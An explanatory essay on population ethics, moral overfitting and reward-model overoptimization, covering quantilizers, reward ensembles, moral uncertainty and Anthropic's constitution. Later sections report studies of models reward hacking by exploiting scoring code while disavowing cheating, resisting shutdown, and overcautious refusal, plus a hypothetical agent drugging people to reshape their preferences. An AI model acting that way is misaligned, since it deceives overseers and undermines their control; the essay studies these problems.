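A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. If both are true, then by transitivity Z is better than A. Anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject one of these steps. Average and critical-level utilitarians reject the first, because they think adding lives barely worth living can make an outcome worse.

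Huemer also distrusts the intuition that Z is worse, because people are bad at grasping very large numbers and may be judging which world they would prefer to live in rather than which world is better. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) that most actual lives, even privileged ones, are not far above the level at which life is barely worth living. If so, Z would seem less terrible, because its enormous population would be living fairly ordinary lives.

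#### Overfitting to bad labels

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson gives a more general reason to side with simple principles. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he objects that philosophers often abandon a theory after one persuasive counterexample. Even if each verdict about a case is probably right, a large set of verdicts almost certainly contains some errors, and a theory flexible enough to fit them all will fit the errors too.

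Adding exceptions to a moral principle could make it less reliable in extreme cases, even though it would match more verdicts. Fitting a more flexible curve to data can have the same effect. Suppose the true relationship is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 but records 2.3 instead of 2 at x = 2. A cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, while the best straight line misses them slightly. At x = 10, where the true value is 10, the line predicts 10.3 and the cubic predicts −84.5.

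The straight line does well here only because the true relationship is linear. Williamson warns against the opposite mistake of neglecting fit with the data. Hanson likewise says that doubts about moral intuitions might, but need not, lead us all the way to a principle as simple as utilitarianism.

Moral verdicts have contained errors. *Moral Overfitting*, by Audrey Powers, gives the example of Kant. His principle of treating all persons as ends seems to condemn unequal marriage, yet he endorsed a husband's superiority over his wife. Powers describes this as adding an ad hoc clause to a good model to fit what people around him believed. He would have got closer to the truth if he had trusted the simple principle more.

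Applying Williamson's argument to population ethics extends it beyond his book's case studies, which come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language (Greco 2025, *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*). In a blog essay, *Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco connects the argument to utilitarians, who accept hard conclusions for the sake of a simple theory. He takes Williamson to be arguing that we must be willing to do this if we want theories that explain our judgments instead of just matching them.

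#### Four tests for blaming the intuition

It is easy to call an inconvenient verdict a mistake. Discussing an old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, Williamson sets four tests for anyone who says that a *heuristic*, a quick and usually reliable rule of thumb, has produced a false counterexample. They can be adapted to the Repugnant Conclusion as follows:

1. **Identify the heuristic.** A natural candidate is the habit of treating all huge numbers as simply "very many".
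2. **Show independently that people use it.** There is some evidence. In a survey from the early 1990s by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000.
3. **Show that it produces the verdict.** If 10 billion and 100 trillion both register as "very many", only the quality of each life is left to compare, and the happier world wins.
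4. **Explain why the word still refers to what the theory claims.** A total utilitarian has to explain why "better" means "containing more total welfare" when people don't use it that way in these cases.

Total utilitarianism does reasonably well on the first three tests, though the survey is about payments for birds rather than comparisons of worlds. The fourth test is harder because average and critical-level utilitarianism fit most of our ordinary judgments equally well, so arguing that "better" refers to whatever makes most of those judgments true doesn't favor total utilitarianism over them.

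Doubts about heuristics could also weaken the arguments for the principle. Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* lists the heuristic of ignoring small differences, which misleads people when many small steps add up to a large one. The devil's bargain, one of the arguments for the principle, relies on such steps.

The list also includes a habit of weighing reasons as if on a scale, so that each adds to the rest. In Williamson's counterexample, someone guesses whether a number drawn from 1 to 12 is even. One reliable witness reports that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, and another that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Each report alone makes an even number 75% likely, but if both are true, the number must be 7. Williamson doesn't draw this conclusion, but if people overuse addition when combining reasons, the same habit might explain part of the appeal of adding up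 welfare.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, suggests that heuristics may lie behind some deeply held moral beliefs, though it is hard to tell which ones. In curve fitting, random errors scatter on both sides of the true line, while a wrong formula produces errors that all go in the same direction. Total utilitarianism seems to give too much weight to huge quantities in Parfit's case, the utility monster and the devil's tickets. This suggests a wrong formula, unless our intuitions share an insensitivity to huge quantities that distorts all three verdicts. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence about the heuristic from outside the disputed cases.

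Powers gives one reason not to dismiss the Repugnant Conclusion as too strange. She recommends fitting moral models to cases that a simple rule generates, rather than to elaborate ones such as a trolley problem with an added runaway tractor. Parfit's case easily meets this standard because it just trades quality of life for numbers of people, but that doesn't make the usual verdict on it true.

### Verdicts that contradict one another

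A gold reward model assigns each answer a number, so its rankings must be transitive. A person's moral judgments can form a cycle, as when they judge A+ better than A, Z better than A+, and A better than Z.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people judge A+ better than A, 95% judge Z better than A+, and 90% judge A better than Z. A standard reward model gives each world a score and turns the difference between two scores into a predicted share of the votes. With the scores that best fit these votes, the model predicts that 52% will choose A over Z, when 90% did, and that 58% will choose A over A+, when only 20% did. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the majority preferences form a cycle and no set of scores can reproduce one.

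Perhaps people would escape by dropping whichever verdict they held least firmly. Arrhenius's impossibility theorems show how much they might have to drop. He has proved several, and *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) contains one with especially weak conditions. Simplified, and with other things equal, they are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
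- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Raising enough people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit.
- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** For some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of people with lives worth living.
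- **Weak Quality Addition.** Adding some group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism meets the first four but violates the last, because enough lives barely worth living always outweigh the terrible ones. Average utilitarianism violates Weak Non-Sadism, because adding a few tormented people can lower the average less than adding many mildly happy ones.

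The theorem assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a barely worthwhile one. Someone who thinks that no quantity of mild contentment could equal one excellent life may deny this, but then has to say where between the two the break comes. Leaving some populations unranked does not avoid the theorem, because each of its conditions requires a comparison between populations.

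Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also take it as proven that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires rejecting some other plausible condition. This weakens the case against total utilitarianism, since every rival also violates a plausible condition, but it doesn't show that the condition total utilitarianism violates is the right one to reject.

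The theorems concern general conditions rather than surveys of what people think, and some people would happily reject a condition. But no scoring function can match the verdicts of someone who finds all five compelling. Any principle will therefore show errors when measured against those verdicts, so an error isn't enough to prove that the principle departs from true value.

### What a divergence curve would measure

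Moral realists can take the contradiction as a sign that at least one of the verdicts is false. On their view, the moral facts determine the curve's shape, even if nobody can discover it. If total utilitarianism is true, proxy and gold are identical and the curve never falls, however repugnant the result seems.

Anti-realists could use a person's own considered judgments, those of a community, or the judgments people would reach after long reflection, and each might give a different curve. Even one person's answer may depend on where their reflection starts. They might accept Z if they start with Huemer's three worlds, but decide that adding people is not harmless if they start by picturing life in Z. On the view that all claims about moral value are false, there is no curve to draw.

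In *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), a series of online essays, the AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner questions the idea of a gold standard. He argues that humans have no unique set of true values for a proxy to depart from. Attributing values to a person means using a simplified model of a physical creature, and several models may explain the same behaviour about equally well. He suggests comparing these models with one another instead. On his account, the trouble begins when optimization produces disagreement between sets of values that agreed in ordinary circumstances.

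A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on the standard. An agent divides 1 trillion units of resources equally among however many people it decides should exist. Each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their share, so a share of 1 unit gives zero welfare. The critical level is 2.

| People (billions) | Welfare of each, and average | Total (billions) | Critical-level sum (billions) |
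|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 46 | 26 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 150 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 230 | 30 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 322 | −78 |
| 368 | 1.0 | 368 | −368 |

The agent maximizes total welfare and ends up with 368 billion people, whichever of three gold standards is used to measure true value. True value rises all the way if the standard is total welfare and falls from the start if it is average welfare. Only the critical-level standard gives the shape that Gao and colleagues measured, with a peak at about 50 billion people and a fall below the starting value at about 106 billion.

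The agent also stops well short of Parfit's extreme. Each person's welfare is still 1.0 at the end, because dividing the resources among more people would lower the total. The Repugnant Conclusion is a ranking of imaginable worlds, and how close a real agent would come to it depends on which worlds the agent could create. Drawing a real curve would therefore require knowing how welfare responds to resources and having some measure of how hard the agent is optimizing.

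Those are hard empirical problems, but the gold standard poses a different kind of problem. Williamson considers training an AI system on a vast set of human answers to thought experiments. The system might learn to answer new ones as people do, but it would copy their mistakes and couldn't distinguish true verdicts from false ones. If people do ignore the size of very large numbers, such a model would rate total utilitarianism lower for that reason alone.

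Holding back some verdicts for testing, as engineers do with comparisons, wouldn't settle the matter either. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to spare, or a clear way to choose what to hold back. She adds that anyone can check a weather forecast by looking at the sky, but it is often unclear when a moral model has failed.

Without an agreed standard, researchers could still follow Steiner's suggestion and plot several candidate standards together. In the invented world, growing from 10 billion people to 50 billion is an improvement by two of the three standards, but growth beyond that is an improvement only by total welfare. The plot would not show where true value peaks, but it would show where the standards begin to conflict, and an agent unsure which of them is right could use that information.

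## Agents that know their principle is an approximation

The policies in the reward experiments could not treat their reward as a stand-in for something else. An agent that reasons about its goals could believe that "reduce suffering" only approximates what matters, and plan accordingly. Whether this belief stops true value from falling depends on what the agent thinks about the principle's errors and whether it cares about them.

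An agent that learns only that its principle is inexact will pick the same plan as before. If the errors are normal and independent of true value, a higher score still means a higher expected value. To choose differently, the agent has to know where the large errors are.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where an agent benefits from knowing how its measure errs. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the measure is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A naive agent prefers an option that measures 10.5 to one that measures −8. An agent that understands the measure infers that their true values are 0.5 and 2, because the alternatives, 20.5 and −18, are practically impossible, so it picks the option that measures −8.

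In principle, the same kind of reasoning could handle extremal failure, but only if the agent's initial beliefs reflect the real risks, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that they would. The agent's beliefs about its own uncertainty become another proxy, because a powerful agent searches for plans that look good according to those beliefs, and a plan that exploits a gap in them will look excellent.

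### When maximizing is the right response to uncertainty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that single-minded optimization can be right even for an agent that is unsure of its goal. He imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One possible reward function rewards each turn spent in the left-hand square, and the other does the same for the right-hand square. If the robot thinks the left-hand function is slightly more likely, its best policy is to go to the left-hand square and stay there forever.

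Armstrong argues that someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have accepted this policy in advance, even though it seems to ignore nearly half of the robot's uncertainty. Before anyone knew which function would be more probable, each had an equal chance of being favoured. An even chance of getting every turn was better than a guaranteed share of the turns, because a robot that goes back and forth wastes some of them in the middle.

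A similar example with money shows when balance is better. Suppose an agent has one budget to divide and gives equal credence to two theories, one on which only relieving pain matters and one on which only knowledge matters. Under *linear* value, each pound does as much good as the one before. Under *square-root* value, spending a quarter of the budget on what a theory values does half as much good, by that theory's standard, as spending all of it.

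| Share for pain relief | Share for knowledge | Expected value, linear | Expected value, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With linear value, every split of the budget is equally good, but if the credence in the pain theory rose to 51%, that theory would get the whole budget. With square-root value, the same change would raise its share only to about 52%.

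Armstrong thinks people fear the results of hard optimization partly because they know that their values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be a poor exchange for one with both. He concludes that an agent's optimization need not cause undue alarm if it meets four conditions:

- It weighs all the candidate reward functions by their probability, instead of following only the likeliest.
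- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the agent doesn't give it an unfairly low probability.
- The candidates are on comparable scales, so that one doesn't attract all the effort just because it is easy to push to a high number.
- The agent's calculations include any diminishing returns.

He thinks the condition about the ideal reward function is the hardest to meet. Learning methods often favour simple hypotheses, and what people care about is probably complicated.

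An agent that is uncertain and balances the theories it knows can still overoptimize if those theories leave out a value. Suppose that in the budget example beauty matters as much as pain relief and knowledge, so true value is the average of the square roots of the three shares. Society starts with an equal split, which is worth 0.58. An agent that has considered only the pain and knowledge theories splits beauty's share equally between the other two. Its own estimate of value rises from 0.58 to 0.71, while true value falls to 0.47.

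How much such mistakes matter also depends on how far the candidates conflict. Armstrong expects small errors to do little harm when a compromise can satisfy every candidate fairly well, but they can do great harm when the candidates oppose each other, as do keeping people happy and *negative utilitarianism*, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

### Dividing confidence among moral theories

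Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to ethics. An agent assigns each moral theory a probability. For each option, it multiplies the value under each theory by that theory's probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. This maximizes expected moral value, and William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of the approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

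Take the agent that divides 1 trillion units of resources among however many people it creates, starting from a population of 10 billion. Value peaks at 368 billion people under total utilitarianism and at about 50 billion under critical-level utilitarianism. An agent that gives each theory a probability of 50% maximizes expected value at about 135 billion people. If critical-level utilitarianism is true, this choice lowers value from 26 billion at the starting population to zero. An agent with correct probabilities avoids expected loss, but its choice can still lower value under the theory that is true.

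The result also depends on how the agent compares theories. If it splits its confidence equally among total, critical-level and average utilitarianism, the best population stays at about 135 billion, because average welfare never exceeds 4.6 while the other two measures reach hundreds of billions. If the agent instead rescales each theory so that, among populations between 10 billion and 368 billion, the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the best choice is to stay at 10 billion. The agent needs some method of comparison, and an error in it could matter as much as an error in any of the theories.

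In the *moral parliament*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with Ord and described in 2009, an agent imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, which is meant to avoid adding up values. Delegates with a tenth of the seats might give way on most questions in return for support on the few that matter most under their theory. A theory can't control the decision just by assigning enormous numbers to the outcomes it ranks highest. But the decision may depend on the rules for bargaining, which Bostrom left largely open, and a value that no delegate represents gets no protection.

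### Choosing well without choosing the best

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) require less knowledge of where a principle goes wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), explains that designers supply a *base distribution* over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from, say, the top 10% of that distribution.

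Restricting the choice to the top 10% in this way makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. In general, if the principle overestimates actions from the base distribution by c on average, and the agent chooses from the top fraction f, the principle overestimates the agent's choices by at most c/f on average.

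The earlier three-answer example shows both the benefit and the difficulty. The good and passable answers each appear 49% of the time, and the bad answer, which the proxy ranks highest, appears 2% of the time.

| Top fraction the agent chooses from | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 51% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

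Choosing from the top 51% beats 0.84, the best result that best-of-n could achieve. But the curve still rises and then falls, and designers can't tell from the proxy score where to stop. Demski and Garrabrant similarly object that designers can keep tightening the fraction, with apparent improvement, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

An agent can evade a KL penalty by doing something terrible very rarely. A quantilizer closes this loophole by limiting the probability of each action separately. If ordinary staff would poison a hospital's water with probability one in a billion, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of their actions would do so with probability at most one in 100 million.

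This protection weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each of which an ordinary person takes one time in ten. A person would complete the plan by chance about once in a million tries. If each harmful step fills the top 10% of the options at its stage, an agent that quantilizes step by step completes the plan every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

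The method also depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains this assumption by saying that teachers may forget to penalize some failures but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This is doubtful in ethics, because people in slave societies often took part in slavery without condemning it. An agent that drew on their ordinary conduct would start from a distribution full of serious wrongs.

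### What ensembles of reward models can detect

Researchers have measured the effects of uncertainty by replacing a single reward model with an *ensemble* of several models that score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues with five proxies that differed only in their random starting settings and the order of their data. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

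They compared three ways of combining the scores. In this invented example, four of the five proxies greatly overrate answer A, while all five agree about answer B:

| Rule | Answer A: 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | Answer B: 1.5 from all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under the two cautious rules, even after drawing 12,500 answers. The plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

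Taking the lowest score lets any single member of the ensemble block a change, even a real improvement. Karwowski and colleagues note that their early-stopping rule has the same drawback, because continuing past the stopping point would almost always lower only one of the possible true rewards, while most of the others would rise.

#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences instead of a gold model. They trained five language models at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each one for each task. The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

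Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of training. On the Reddit summaries, answers selected by these ensembles beat the original policy's answers 90% of the time, as judged by a larger evaluator. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their initial training and 85.3% for single reward models.

Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Its summaries became twice as long when it was optimized for quality, and left out numbers when it was optimized for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once a policy moves far from their training data.

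Disagreement among the members can't reveal an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can identify such an error. If five judges all score an answer 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring 3 too high. The scores are identical either way, so finding the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

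Adding more judges helps little if their errors are correlated. For J judges of equal reliability with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, Afrin and Shihab calculate the effective number of independent judges as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand to about 2. In the researchers' audit of real models, panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5. On school mathematics problems with up to 32 answers to choose from, a panel of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge. No other rule for combining the judges' scores clearly did better than the plain mean. However, the model writing the answers was rarely right, and a search among 32 answers puts far less optimization pressure on the judges than one among 12,500.

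Moral theories can share errors too. Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism disagree about creating people, so an agent that consulted all three would see them conflict before it filled the world with lives barely worth living. But all three imply that a utility monster should get every meal, and if that is wrong, their agreement is no evidence that the action is safe. Theories based on one society's moral judgments could likewise all ignore animals. These comparisons are inferences, since the experiments tested reward models, not moral theories.

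#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

An agent can also detect unfamiliar options directly, without relying on disagreement among its judges. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers to school mathematics questions. The network predicted poorly when an answer was unusual, so the researchers subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They sampled up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of correct choices at the best-performing number of samples and at 512.

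| Questions | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. On the two sets that differed from the network's training questions, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best. By analogy, an agent in an unfamiliar situation might do better to act conventionally than to follow its principle, even cautiously. But a competent model's typical answer to a mathematics question is often right, while conventional moral conduct has sometimes been badly wrong.

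*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes refining the general approach by giving each answer a probability distribution over possible rewards and using a formula to derive the score to optimize from that distribution. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) questions the approach's safety, arguing that conservative training on fixed data can make reasoning models exploit rewards more when they later train on new answers. If the damage grows faster than the level of conservatism, as one of the paper's propositions assumes, extra caution does disproportionate harm beyond a certain point.

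### Knowing what people intended and acting on it

In the ensemble experiments, researchers built the caution into the score, so the policy could not ignore uncertainty. An agent that reasons about its own goals may be able to ignore it, which is the main objection to relying on the agent's awareness that its principle is approximate.

An agent might value the principle itself. People do not stop liking cake when they learn that a taste for sugar evolved because it helped their ancestors find nourishing food. Similarly, an agent trained to reduce suffering could understand that its designers wanted something broader but treat this only as a fact about them, which would give it no reason of its own to correct the principle.

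METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides evidence that a model can know what people intended without acting on it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that models from several developers obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The models showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so misunderstanding the request does not explain their behaviour.

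The findings do not show that the models valued the score for its own sake. Training may have taught them to exploit scoring code in one setting and to condemn doing so in another, without giving them a stable goal that covered both. Either explanation, though, poses much the same problem for someone relying on the agent's understanding to prevent harm.

The problem varies between models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, tested five models in four scenarios adapted from work by the groups METR and Palisade. The scenarios involved chess, a research task and attempts to shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 showed the most such behaviour, often even when its instructions forbade it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 showed less than Claude 3.7. This suggests that the behaviour isn't an inevitable result of greater ability, but the test doesn't show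 why the models differ, and Claude 3.5, one of the models tested, also judged the results.

Designers could instead try to make an agent care about what people would approve of, and treat "reduce suffering" only as a guide to that. The agent would then have a reason to ask people for new judgments, which reduced overoptimization when researchers supplied them to reward models. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent might also have a reason to change what people want. They imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. Giving everyone the drug would make their preferences very easy to satisfy.

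One partial remedy is to get feedback about a situation from outside it. In ethics, this could mean asking people who are awake whether permanent sedation is acceptable, and ignoring approval from anyone whose preferences the agent has altered. The designers would still have to specify what counts as altering a preference, since an honest argument can also change someone's preferences.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

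In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tries not to give Claude a single principle to maximize. Unlike the company's earlier list of separate rules, this long document, which Anthropic uses in training, explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes.

The constitution generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation becomes emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about them. Anthropic's over-trained models of 2022 behaved much like this.

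Under the document's guidance on moral uncertainty, Claude should spread its confidence across different ethical views instead of adopting one framework, and should revise principles and intuitions in light of each other. The guidance leaves open what moral claims refer to. In these respects it is closer to reflective equilibrium than to a fixed target, although it includes no formula for weighing one view against another.

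Claude should also keep a strong default toward conventional behaviour, and treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This resembles a quantilizer's reliance on ordinary actions, and both are weaker safeguards when the actions or values they rely on are bad. A few hard constraints, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter how persuasive the argument for breaking them. They restrict Claude's own actions rather than give it goals to pursue, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing to act.

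None of this removes optimization from training, where the policy can still learn whatever a grader mistakes for good judgment.

The evidence that the approach works is indirect. Kundu and colleagues prevented evasiveness by using helpfulness comparisons, which supports combining several considerations, but their standard was much simpler than the constitution. Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly after the constitution, was still overcautious in the tests of robotic health attendants, though those tests can't isolate the constitution's effect. To test the approach directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on the constitution and another on a single principle, optimize both increasingly hard, and have people judge the results at each stage.
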